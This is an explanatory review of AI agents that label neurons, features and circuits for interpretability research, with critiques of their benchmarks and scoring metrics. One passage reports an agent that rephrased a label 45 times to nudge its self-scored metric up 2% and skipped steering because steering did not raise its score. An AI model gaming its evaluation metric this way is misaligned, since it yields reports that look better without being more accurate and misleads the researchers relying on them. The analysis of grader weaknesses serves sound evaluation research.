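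Agents also overlook evidence in longer investigations. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) studied more than 25,000 runs by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks included working out the structure of a hidden electrical circuit and identifying the ions in a solution. In 68% of the records analysed, the agent failed to use at least one result it had obtained. In 26%, the agent revised a belief because a result had refuted it, and in only 7% it used several independent tests to assess one hypothesis.

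These percentages are less alarming than they look, because a single unused result puts a run in the 68%, even if that result doesn't matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in each record, so the percentages depend on how well it recognised these mistakes, including its own.

An agent may also give the answer it expected before it saw the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested this in biology by taking questions with a known answer and either removing or reversing the evidence for it. With the evidence removed, agents built on Claude models still earned 77% of the credit for the original answer, even though they had noticed that the evidence was missing. Reversing the evidence often didn't change the answer either, and most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict.

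An interpretability agent has less reason to distrust surprising results than a scientist, who might reasonably doubt data that contradict well-established biology, because the agent's task is to describe what the target model does, including anything strange. For example, if a function returns "undefined" for Peru, an agent that expects a capital city could treat this as a glitch and still report that the function maps countries to capitals.

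### Telling noise from structure

An agent that sees an unexpected value from a noisy numeric function in *FIND* has to decide whether the function follows a different rule around that input or the noise was large.

The simplest way to check for noise is to query the same input twice. A function without noise returns the same value both times, so a second query at x = 6 would have shown GPT-4 that the values in the middle of the drop weren't random. The team's prompt allows repeated queries.

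If the two values differ, the agent can collect more and average them. The average of n repeats typically differs from the true value by about σ/√n (the standard error), where σ is the standard deviation of a single output.

Suppose a function seems to return x, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and a query at 20 returns 26. That result is two standard deviations too high, which could easily be chance. The average of nine repeats has a standard error of 3/√9 = 1. If that average is still close to 26, it is six standard errors from the expected value, and the rule almost certainly fails there. If it is about 20, the first result was noise. Halving the standard error would take four times as many queries.

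An agent that checks many inputs will see some large deviations by chance. If the noise is normally distributed, about 5 in 100 single outputs are more than two standard deviations from the true value. The agent should therefore test a suspicious input with new queries and exclude the value that made it suspicious.

Repeating tests also leaves fewer queries for other places. With 120 queries at random places, an agent has a 9% chance of missing a region of length 5. If it instead tests 30 places four times each, the chance rises to 55%. It is usually better to test many places once and repeat only the tests whose results look odd.

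Querying nearby inputs can also help, because the outputs inside a corrupted region are almost constant. If the function is otherwise a slope, several neighbouring inputs that all return about 64 are hard to explain as noise.

Agents can't recover some details even by repeating queries. For example, some of the functions add Poisson noise, which is never negative, so the average of many outputs settles above the true value. An agent can't tell from queries alone whether the extra amount comes from the noise or from a constant in the function.

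*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) shows how noise affects an agent's answers. On a benchmark where the agent has to recover a network of links, its chance of getting the whole network right fell sharply even at moderate noise, while its score for individual links fell slowly. On two equation benchmarks, a little noise made the numbers less accurate, but the form of the equation was still recoverable. With more noise, several different equations fitted the data equally well within the query budget. An agent that gets the general behaviour right but the exact rule wrong hasn't necessarily reasoned badly, because the data may not determine the exact rule.

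### How an average score hides the mistake

Benchmarks can miss these mistakes too, because averaging the error over the whole function often hides them. Take |x| again, but suppose the function returns its average value, 64, between 40 and 50. An agent that misses this region and answers |x| is wrong by 14 to 24 there. Over the whole range, its normalised squared error is about 14.4/5,542, or 0.003, far below the limit of 0.1 in *FIND*, so the answer passes.

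GPT-4's misplaced drop passes too. Its code is wrong by about 9 for several units, but its normalised error is only about 0.04.

A grader could catch missed exceptions by scoring them separately, but it would need a different formula or threshold. With the current ones, the answer |x| would have an error of about 369/4,096, or 0.09, on the interval from 40 to 50 alone and would still pass. A better test would check whether the agent found the interval at all. The prompt already asks for its bounds, so a grader could measure how much the reported interval overlaps with the real one. The team suggests that other researchers use the benchmark for targeted tests of this kind.

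Factual relations have a similar problem, since only two of the ten test items come from the exception. If a description misses the exception and the judge guesses on those two items, the expected score is still (8 + 2/3)/10, or 0.87. Using five items from the exception would lower this to 0.67.

The judge may also be able to pick the right option without guessing. Suppose the description is "maps countries to capitals" and the options are "Peru → undefined", "ruby → red" and "Nile → Africa". Only the first contains a country, so the judge could choose it for that reason and credit the agent with an exception it never found. A stricter test would offer both "Peru → undefined" and "Peru → Lima".

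### Which remedies catch which mistakes?

Evenly spaced queries are the best protection against missing a region of known minimum length, but they can fail on a periodic function. If a sine wave repeats every 5 units and the queries are 5 units apart, every output is the same and the function looks constant. An agent can avoid this by dividing the range into equal strips and picking a random point in each. Two neighbouring points can then be almost two strips apart, so the agent needs 103 queries instead of 51 to guarantee hitting every region of length 5.

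An agent can't sample words at even intervals, so it has to divide them into categories. Testing one country from each continent would reveal an exception for South America. But the exceptions in *FIND* also include books written before 1900, red gemstones and people whose names begin with T. An agent that sorted names by country or gender could easily miss the exception for names beginning with T.

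Once the agent has one input inside a region and one outside, it can find the boundary by bisection. Suppose a function returns |x| except between 40 and 50, and the agent has seen 38 return 38 and 43 return 64. It queries the midpoint, 40.5, and gets about 64, so the boundary must be between 38 and 40.5. Each query halves the interval, and nine queries narrow it from 5 units to about 0.01. But bisection can't find the region itself. On a noisy function, one misleading output can also send the search the wrong way unless the agent repeats each step.

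Starting the agent from exemplars helped GPT-4 on the word functions, but that doesn't show that exemplars help with exceptions. For a real neuron, they could make exceptions harder to find. If a neuron responds to every country except those in South America, its exemplars, the inputs that activate it most, will include no South American countries, and the agent won't be able to tell from them that any are missing.

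JafariRaviz and colleagues tested two ways to make an agent search more widely. The first splits the queries among several independent runs and keeps the best result. With 48 queries in total, two runs raised GPT-5's average from 72% to 83% of the maximum, and four runs raised it to 75%. A single run could have made the same queries, so the improvement suggests that GPT-5 used its queries poorly in a single run.

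The second replaces the agent's history at regular intervals with a summary that lists its queries in order and points out the largest gaps between them. With six summaries, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 33% to 62%. This seems especially suitable for corrupted regions, because the summary directs the agent to places it hasn't looked, whatever it believes about the function.

None of these methods helps an agent that misreads its results. Running the proposed code on all the data collected so far would catch a mistake like GPT-4's misplaced drop, but not an exception that the agent never sampled.

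*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a more general safeguard that requires the agent to record how strongly it believes each hypothesis and link every change in belief to specific evidence. Without this protocol, the agent moved between hypotheses, tests and results without ever stating an updated belief. With it, the hypotheses the agent eventually supported and those it rejected had started with similar levels of belief, which suggests that its conclusions depended on the evidence rather than on its initial beliefs. The record makes mistakes easier for a person to find, but the agent still interprets the evidence, so it could link a belief to a number it has misread.

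Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that better scaffolding (the prompts and software around a model) can fix these habits. They found that the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold for only 1.5%. But they compared two general-purpose scaffolds, neither designed to spread queries evenly or to check an answer against earlier results. The gains from prompts and summaries in the other experiments suggest that more specific help can make a larger difference, at least for the models tested there.

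## Do agents describe real neurons and features better than one-pass labelling?

Agents have outperformed one-pass labelling on neurons in vision models, although part of their lead may come from stronger backbones. Results for features in language models conflict. The agent SAGE wrote better labels than a one-pass labeller with the same backbone. Another agent only matched Delphi, a widely used labelling library, and the gain reported for a third, InterpAgent, could be due to chance.

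Real neurons and features have no known correct labels, so researchers have to score a label by how well it predicts what activates the component. Much of the disagreement comes from how they do this scoring.

### MAIA on vision neurons

MAIA, a 2024 agent built on GPT-4V, studies a neuron by writing short Python programs. These programs can fetch the 15 ImageNet photos that activate the neuron most, generate images from a text prompt, edit images and measure the neuron's activation on the resulting images. For example, MAIA can generate an image of a dog on grass, replace the dog with a lion and compare the two activations.

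Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three models: ResNet-152, which classifies images; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and the image half of CLIP, which learned to match images with text. They compared its labels with those of MILAN, the one-pass labeller from 2022. Eight interpretability researchers also labelled a quarter of the neurons using the same tools as MAIA.

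The team scored the labels in three steps:

1. GPT-4 turns each label into prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven that shouldn't. Three labels give 42 prompts.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts that fit each label best and the seven that fit it worst.
3. An image generator makes the images, and the team measures the neuron's activation on them.

The table shows the average activation on the images that should activate the neuron, so higher is better.

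| Target model | MILAN | MAIA (GPT-4V) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three models, mostly because of neurons in later layers, which tend to be easier to interpret. In ResNet-152, the two methods scored almost the same until the last group of layers, where MAIA scored 7.10 and MILAN 5.41.

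The paper describes MAIA as often on par with the experts. This is true for CLIP, but the experts were clearly ahead on ResNet-152 and probably ahead on DINO too. Weighting each layer's score by its number of neurons reproduces the DINO averages above for MILAN and MAIA, but gives the experts about 2.8 instead of 1.97.

The comparison with MILAN doesn't show how much the experiments helped, because GPT-4V is far more capable than MILAN. Removing some of MAIA's tools is a better test. When MAIA could only look at exemplars, CLIP neurons had an average activation 0.44 higher on images that should activate them than on images that shouldn't. When it could generate images, the difference was 1.87. The improvement was much smaller on ResNet-152 (1.99 to 2.23) and DINO (1.85 to 2.21), and the test used only about 25 neurons per model.

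On the 85 synthetic neurons, where the correct concept is known, people judged which of two labels was closer to it. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time. The second result is effectively a tie, because ten people judged each of about 21 neurons, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points even if every judgement was independent. The test also shows only which label is closer, so the preferred label can still be wrong.

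The team also tested whether MAIA's findings were useful. They trained a classifier on photos of four dog breeds in which each breed tended to appear against a particular background. MAIA examined 50 of the classifier's neurons and selected 22 as responding to one breed whatever the background. A new classifier that used only these 22 neurons was 83.7% accurate when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original. With 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method from the same data, accuracy was 75.7%. This is good evidence that MAIA found something true about the neurons, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a label.

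### Where MAIA went wrong

Some of MAIA's mistakes came from its tools. The image editor often failed at unusual requests, such as replacing a person with a vase, and the image generator sometimes applied a property to the wrong object. MAIA could then draw conclusions from images that didn't show what it had asked for. With a better generator, DALL-E 3, the average activation on images that should activate the neuron rose from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152, but fell slightly for DINO.

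Other errors came from stopping too soon. In one run, MAIA generated an underwater image that activated a neuron more than any exemplar had, then gave the neuron a label specific to that image without testing anything else.

The team's prompt may have encouraged this, because it told MAIA to update its hypotheses only when new images produced higher activations than earlier ones. But a low activation can be just as informative. If a neuron supposedly responds to underwater scenes and a picture of a coral reef doesn't activate it, the label is probably wrong.

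The scoring can also miss incomplete labels, because all the test images come from the labels. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and cars, but MAIA, MILAN and the expert all mention only dogs. None of the prompts will deliberately include a car, so leaving cars out won't lower any label's score.

### Later agents for vision models

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) tried to keep an agent from stopping too soon. Their agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and looks for visual details that a model relies on to recognise an object.

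Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of Claude writes prompts for two sets of images, one with the detail and one without. If the target's scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA has to investigate again. In one run, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. The check showed that the highest scores came from images of children playing with the bear, so SAIA revised its answer.

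The team built 130 models with known weaknesses, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when the bird isn't on a beach. SAIA did better than agents without the check, and its descriptions became more predictive over successive rounds. Some of that improvement is expected, since SAIA keeps working until its description predicts the target's scores well enough. SAIA also found plausible weaknesses in real models. CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

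Other researchers have adapted MAIA to run on cheaper models. Camuñas, Li and colleagues presented OpenMAIA, which uses open-source models, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent on local vision-language models to label visual concepts. The agent has to conclude after 25 rounds and give a confidence score from 0 to 100.

A causal test of a vision feature may not require an agent. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, researchers give a vision-language model an empty image, artificially activate one feature in its vision encoder and ask the model what it sees. If the feature represents dogs, the model should describe a dog. The explanations improved with larger language models. The paper presents this method as a complement to labelling from exemplars.

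### How to score a label for a language feature

Researchers use several tests for features in language models. Each one catches different mistakes:

- **Simulation**, which OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL, compares the activations predicted from the label with the real ones.
- **Detection** shows a language model some sentences and asks which ones activate the feature, according to the label.
- **Fuzzing** highlights tokens in a sentence and asks whether those are the ones that activate the feature.
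- **Generation** has a language model write new text that fits the label, and measures whether the feature activates on it.

Suppose a feature activates on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't", and its label is "negative contractions". Generation exposes the mistake quickly, because much of the new text will contain contractions that don't activate the feature. Detection may miss it if the non-activating sentences are chosen at random, because few of them will contain a contraction and the label will still separate them well from the activating ones.

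But generation is poor at detecting labels that are too narrow. If a feature responds to both "can't" and Spanish verbs, the label "the word can't" can get a perfect generation score even though it omits the Spanish verbs.

The "can't" feature is a real one that Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in Qwen3-4B and reported in *SAGE*. A one-pass label had described it as detecting contractions with "n't". Their agent, also called SAGE, runs on GPT-5 and starts with ten exemplars and four hypotheses. It writes a test text for each hypothesis and uses the feature's activations to accept, reject or refine it. For another feature, which the one-pass labeller had linked to locks in multithreaded code, SAGE also tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door." The feature stayed inactive, so SAGE added to its description that the feature doesn't respond to ordinary uses of "lock".

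The team compared SAGE with the one-pass method of Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, using GPT-5 and the same exemplars for both. They tested ten features in each of twelve layers, four from each of three models. SAGE raised the average generation score from 0.30 to 0.59. The average score for predicting activations on unseen text rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71, and the gain was 0.05 or less in eight of the twelve layers.

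Both methods used the same backbone, so this is the clearest evidence that experiments improve labels. But SAGE accepts a hypothesis when text written to fit it activates the feature, and the generation score measures almost the same thing. So the smaller gain on unseen text is probably a better measure of how much better SAGE's labels describe the features.

### How InterpAgent refines a label

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built InterpAgent, which can find features as well as explain them. To find features related to Spanish, for example, it compares every feature's activations on Spanish prompts with its activations on other prompts. Features with large and statistically significant differences become candidates, and a language model then removes those that don't look relevant. In a test on language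 families, the language model kept only 0.2% to 4.0% of the candidates.

It then explains a feature as follows:

1. The backbone writes a one-pass label from exemplars.
2. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right, and 12 similar ones that shouldn't.
3. InterpAgent runs the prompts through the target model and scores the label on seven metrics.
4. The backbone looks at the weakest scores and writes a revised label, which goes through the same tests. It can do this up to four times.
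5. InterpAgent ranks the labels on each metric, averages the ranks and puts the label with the best average first.

Detection and fuzzing are two of the seven metrics. For two more, a language model rates how well individual examples fit the label and how well the label describes the exemplars as a whole. A fifth compares the label's wording with the examples numerically. The last two, a p-value and Cohen's d, are statistics on the activations. Cohen's d is the difference between the average activations on the two groups of prompts, divided by their pooled standard deviation.

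InterpAgent flags a feature as polysemantic if two labels with different meanings both score well and each beats the other on at least one metric. It flagged one feature whose best labels were "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies".

One feature in the language model Gemma-2 shows how refinement can help. The one-pass label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, but did not mention that the text was in informal French. All four revisions mentioned French, and the best one had a Cohen's d of 2.53, compared with 0.00 for the original.

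The same example also shows how noisy the scores are. The third revision described informal French phrases about technology and troubleshooting, and the fourth was almost identical. But the third had a Cohen's d of −0.72, meaning that the prompts that should have activated the feature activated it less than the controls did, while the fourth had a d of 1.39. The difference must come largely from which prompts the backbone happened to write.

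The detection and fuzzing metrics also have problems. Detection uses only five examples of each kind. For fuzzing, InterpAgent highlights one or two random tokens in a sentence that activates the feature. The label scores higher if the language model attributes the activation to those tokens. But random tokens usually aren't the cause, so an accurate label could lower the score.

### Did the refined labels win by chance?

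Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined label ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These percentages are not strong evidence for refinement, because each feature had up to four refined labels and only one one-pass label. With five equally good labels and independent scores, a refined label would rank first 80% of the time.

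The full results show how often each label ranked first, as a percentage of features:

| Backbone and layer | Features | One-pass | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
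| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

With Gemini, the one-pass label came first about as often as expected by chance. With Claude, it came first for 10 of the 60 features, compared with the 12 expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, it came first far more often than any single revision.

The 80% figure is correct if the labels' scores are independent, but revisions of the same label are often similar. If all four revisions were identical, the one-pass label would come first half the time by chance. The rate at which it would come first by chance is therefore between 20% and 50%.

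This makes the results for Gemini and Claude look better, since their one-pass labels won at or slightly below the bottom of that range. GPT-4o mini's one-pass labels won about 37% of the time, which could mean that refinement helped, did nothing or made the labels worse. GPT-4o mini's first revision won so rarely that it was probably often worse than the one-pass label.

The win rates alone aren't enough to show which method gives better descriptions. A better test would compare the one-pass label with only the agent's final revision, using new prompts that weren't generated from either label.

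Refinement costs more than one-pass labelling but is still cheap. With GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent used 13 model calls per feature instead of one, and the cost per feature rose from $0.0002 to $0.006. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate about $0.12 per feature with GPT-5.4.

InterpAgent can also test a label by steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs. When it raised a feature it had linked to Spanish, the model completed "Hello, my name is" with "Carlos" instead of "Michael". This is stronger evidence than a high detection score because it shows the feature affects what the model writes. But steering is optional and doesn't count towards the ranking by default.

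### The agent that only matched Delphi

In their LessWrong post *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne first looked for mistakes in one-pass labels of features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They used Delphi, which scores its labels by detection and fuzzing, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the backbone.

They checked the first 50 features by hand and judged that 19 labels (38%) failed:

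- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the text that activates the feature when its main role is to influence the next word.
- Two were factually wrong. One described a feature as detecting "short substrings" when it actually responds to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were too long or unclear. One used 89 words to list days and times, when "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough.

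The sample was only 50 features from one layer, so the failure rate could easily be 25% or 50% in a larger sample. The two researchers also both chose the criteria and applied them.

They then built an agent to avoid these mistakes. It could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, write sentences to disprove its own hypothesis, steer the model and score its draft labels. They also asked human interpretability experts to write explanations using Neuronpedia. All three methods covered the same 27 features:

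| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The embedding score compares texts numerically. The agent and Delphi nearly tied, each with the best average on 13 features, while the experts had the best average on one. Haklay and colleagues' test on circuits had a similar result. The post's summary gives the experts a score of 58%, but that is only their detection score. Their average, 67.6%, is the figure to compare with the other averages.

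### Is the metric or the agent at fault?

The metric penalised some good explanations. Delphi's label for one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, but it scored 59%. The extra detail makes the explanation more complete but also gives the language model more ways to misapply it.

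The same thing happened with a feature that predicts a next word related to applications. The expert's description of this effect scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5%. Detection scores measure how well a description identifies the sentences that activate a feature, so they don't show whether it correctly describes the feature's effect on the output. The researchers estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind.

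But the agent made mistakes that a better metric wouldn't have fixed. It forgot findings from earlier in long investigations, and it kept revising bad hypotheses when it should have started again. In several runs, it reached a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one.

Some of the agent's failures arose because it could score its own drafts and so learned during a run which wording scored higher. On one feature, it tested four theories, then rephrased its answer 45 times to raise the score by 2%. It rarely used steering, the tool meant for features that influence the next word, because the results didn't raise its score.

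Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores may be close to a ceiling, because many features have no clean description. Scores were indeed lower for features whose activations were spread over many tokens. But a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the ceiling. Choosing labels by score raises the score, so the script's labels were not necessarily better.

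The metric therefore seems to be the bigger problem in this comparison. The agent was supposed to fix errors that barely affect detection and fuzzing scores, so equal scores don't show whether it fixed them. In a few runs on features where Delphi had failed, the agent did find the right answer. For example, it identified a feature as responding to words about television, where Delphi's explanation was the preposition "on". A fair test would have people use each explanation, without knowing which method wrote it, to predict both weak activations and the effects of steering.

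### Neurons with several meanings

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, use GPT-4o to write a separate label for each of a polysemantic neuron's meanings:

1. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of the exemplars, keeping every plausible pattern.
2. It splits them into simple statements, each with one condition.
3. A clustering program groups statements with similar wording and picks one from each group.
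4. GPT-4o revises each chosen statement up to five times. Each time it writes eight versions, and the one that best predicts the neuron's activations survives.

NeuronScope is only partly an interpretability agent, because GPT-4o sees how well its labels score but doesn't choose new inputs to test.

Liu and colleagues tested it on 200 neurons in each of four layers of three language models. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and two to three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revision raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. In layer 5 of Llama, for example, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51.

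This shows that revision improved the score, but not that NeuronScope beats one-pass labelling. The paper compares the revised labels with NeuronScope's own labels before revision, and it compares NeuronScope with another method only through examples. Some of the gain may also come from choosing the best of up to 40 versions. If the paper used the same texts to choose the best version and to report its score, as its description suggests, a version that did well by luck would look better than it is.

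The number of meanings is also uncertain. In the paper's worked example, NeuronScope gives a Llama neuron six labels but counts some meanings more than once, since three of the labels are about the "#" symbol or the start of a comment in code. It also loses another meaning completely, as none of the six labels mentions words such as "calculate" and "compute", which were in the original descriptions.

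## Can agents work out what each part of a circuit does, and at which step do they fail?

Agents can usually tell what kind of job a component does in a small circuit, but they are much less reliable at explaining how it does that job. The main evidence is AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark that Khan and colleagues published in June 2026 with their agent HyVE. The three strongest backbone models nearly always formed sensible hypotheses but had trouble testing them. Some experiments didn't address the whole hypothesis, and others had code that didn't run.

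### Transformers trained to follow a program

The benchmark's circuits come from small transformers that *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trained to follow known programs. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what attention heads and MLP layers can do. Tracr can compile such a program directly into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of a trained model. *InterpBench* therefore trained a new transformer to copy the compiled one component by component.

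Take the "x"-counting program. On the input "c x a", it first gives the tokens the marks 0, 1, 0 and then averages the marks up to each position, which gives the running fractions 0, 1/2, 1/3. The training imposes three requirements on the new transformer:

- It has to give the right output.
- If a component in the circuit receives its activation from a different input, the output has to change as the program predicts. For example, the marks for "x x a" are 1, 1, 0. If the model is reading "c x a" but its marking component has the activation from "x x a", it has to return 1, 1, 2/3.
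- If a component outside the circuit receives its activation from a different input, the output has to stay the same.

The team added the third requirement itself. Without it, a model could meet the first two even if components outside the circuit performed part of the computation.

The resulting answer key is reliable on which component carries which information, but less so on whether the rest of the model can be removed. When the team replaced the activations of every component outside the running-fraction circuit with their averages, none of the model's outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original value, and only 84% stayed within 0.25, which is a large error for a number between 0 and 1. These errors could arise even if those components don't help to count "x" tokens, because the training lets them add a constant amount to the output, and replacing so many at once is a harsh test.

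Khan and colleagues left out two models trained on the Mary-and-John task and traced each component of the other 84 circuits back to its program. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists 120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads. The largest circuit has ten components.

### Could a backbone already know the answers?

Questions about these circuits are harder to answer from memory than questions about the published circuits that Haklay and colleagues used, which a backbone may have memorised. Nobody had written papers on what each component of these 84 models does. The training also assigned each of a program's attention heads to a random head in the same layer. For example, head 0 does the averaging in the compiled version of the running-fraction model, but head 2 does it in the trained version.

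This protection has limits. The running fraction is a standard example for Tracr, so a backbone might recognise the task from a few inputs and outputs. Given that the circuit consists of one MLP layer and one attention head, it can then guess which component marks the tokens and which averages the marks. Gupta and colleagues also released the circuit labels with the models, and Khan and colleagues have since published their descriptions of all 163 components, so a later backbone may have been trained on both.

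### How HyVE investigates a component

HyVE receives up to five examples of the model's inputs and outputs for each circuit and studies one component at a time. Khan and colleagues describe a run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the MLP layer of the running-fraction circuit.

In the observation stage, HyVE can measure activations but not change them. It compared the layer's outputs for "x", "c", "a" and "b". The output vector for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, which were 0.04 to 0.07 away from one another. From this, HyVE hypothesised that the layer writes a signal for whether the current token is "x", wherever it appears.

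The validation stage requires a causal intervention. HyVE replaced the layer's activation on an "x" with its activation on a "c", then did the reverse. The model's output shifted almost as far as if the layer's answer for that token had flipped (normalised effects of about 0.97 and 0.99), and HyVE accepted the hypothesis.

Khan and colleagues show HyVE the five possible roles only after it has studied every component, so that the roles don't restrict its hypotheses. HyVE then gives each component one role and a one-sentence description.

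| Role | What the component does | Number in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms each position separately, for example by doubling a number | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals into one | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions as a count, fraction or total | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of the current token | 15 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

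HyVE correctly called the MLP layer an indicator. Finally, it summarized the whole task as outputting, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that equal "x".

HyVE tries up to three hypotheses per component and can run code up to five times in each stage that uses code. It is instructed to reject a hypothesis when the result is ambiguous. If it accepts none of the three, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and moves on.

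### How well the four backbones did

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with three proprietary models and one open model, Qwen-3-Coder-30B.

| Backbone | Correct role | Quality of component description | Correct task description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

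The role scores look high partly because guessing is easy. An agent that always answered "mapper" would score 72/163, or 0.44. An agent could guess better from the component's name alone, which shows whether it is an MLP layer or an attention head. All the aggregators and routers in the benchmark are attention heads, and everything else is an MLP layer, so answering "mapper" for every MLP layer and "aggregator" for every head would score (72 + 32)/163, or 0.64. Both baselines are calculated from the published counts. Qwen's 0.67 is barely above the second baseline, and Claude gets only about 40% of the way from 0.64 to a perfect score.

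The descriptions are a stricter test, but their scores use a different scale. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each rate a description 0, 1 or 2. Khan and colleagues take the lower rating and halve it, so a partly correct description scores 0.5. Claude's 0.58 could mean that 58% of its descriptions were fully correct and the rest were wrong, or that 16% were fully correct and the rest partly correct.

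The agent's description of the attention head in the running-fraction circuit was partly correct. The agent recognised that the head computes the fraction of "x" tokens so far, but claimed that it attends more to "x" tokens than to others. The head actually attends equally to every earlier position and averages the marks there, which are 1 for "x" and 0 for any other token. On "c x a", equal attention gives (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3, which is correct. If the head gave "x" twice the weight of each other token, the result would be 2/4, or 1/2.

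The judges' ratings seem reasonable, since they agreed with human ratings nearly as closely as two people agreed with each other (0.75 against 0.80 on 110 descriptions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Both judges are also backbones in the comparison, but neither consistently favoured its own descriptions. The gap between Claude and Gemini is too small to matter, since the GPT-5.4 judge put Gemini ahead by 0.01 and the Gemini judge put Claude ahead by the same amount.

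Gemini's lead on task descriptions is more convincing. In three repeated runs on 31 of the tasks, it averaged 0.86, compared with 0.72 for Claude. But an agent can describe a task without understanding the circuit, just as a person who sees that "c x a" produces 0, 1/2, 1/3 might guess the rule without knowing anything about the model's components. HyVE is even instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. The task score therefore measures some mixture of explaining the circuit and spotting a pattern in its outputs.

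Running the full benchmark cost about $34 with Gemini, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $148 with Claude. GPT-5.4 cost about $0.48 per component, roughly four times Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's estimate for labelling a feature with the same model.

### Where the investigations break down

Khan and colleagues also examined the steps separately. They had people rate the hypotheses and validation plans for 17 components on a scale from 0 to 2, but the figures for code cover the whole benchmark.

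| Backbone | Hypothesis follows from the observation | Plan tests the hypothesis | Code runs without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% |

The three proprietary models rarely failed when forming hypotheses. A score of 1.94 means that 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from what the agent had observed and one followed partly. Only seven of Qwen's followed fully, and it tended to add details it had no evidence for. In one partly supported hypothesis, from a circuit that detects spam words, the agent had seen that an MLP layer was strongly active at every position and proposed that the layer collects information from earlier tokens. Nothing it had observed suggested this, and an MLP layer works on each token separately.

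In these ratings, a hypothesis can count as following from the observation and still be wrong. One of the paper's authors rated all the hypotheses alone.

The plans were weaker. An agent hypothesised that the averaging head reads the marks from earlier positions and writes the running fraction. It planned to replace the head's activation with its average and see whether the output changed. A change would show that the circuit needs the head, but not whether the head attends equally to all positions or prefers "x" tokens, so the experiment couldn't have caught the mistake in the head's description. Reading the attention weights on "c x a" could have caught it, since equal attention would give each token about a third of the weight.

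The exact plan scores are uncertain. The two human raters agreed only modestly (0.37 on the same scale), and the difference between Claude and Gemini is three points over 17 components. GPT-5.4's lead is more reliable because the LLM judges also rated its plans best when they scored every plan in the benchmark.

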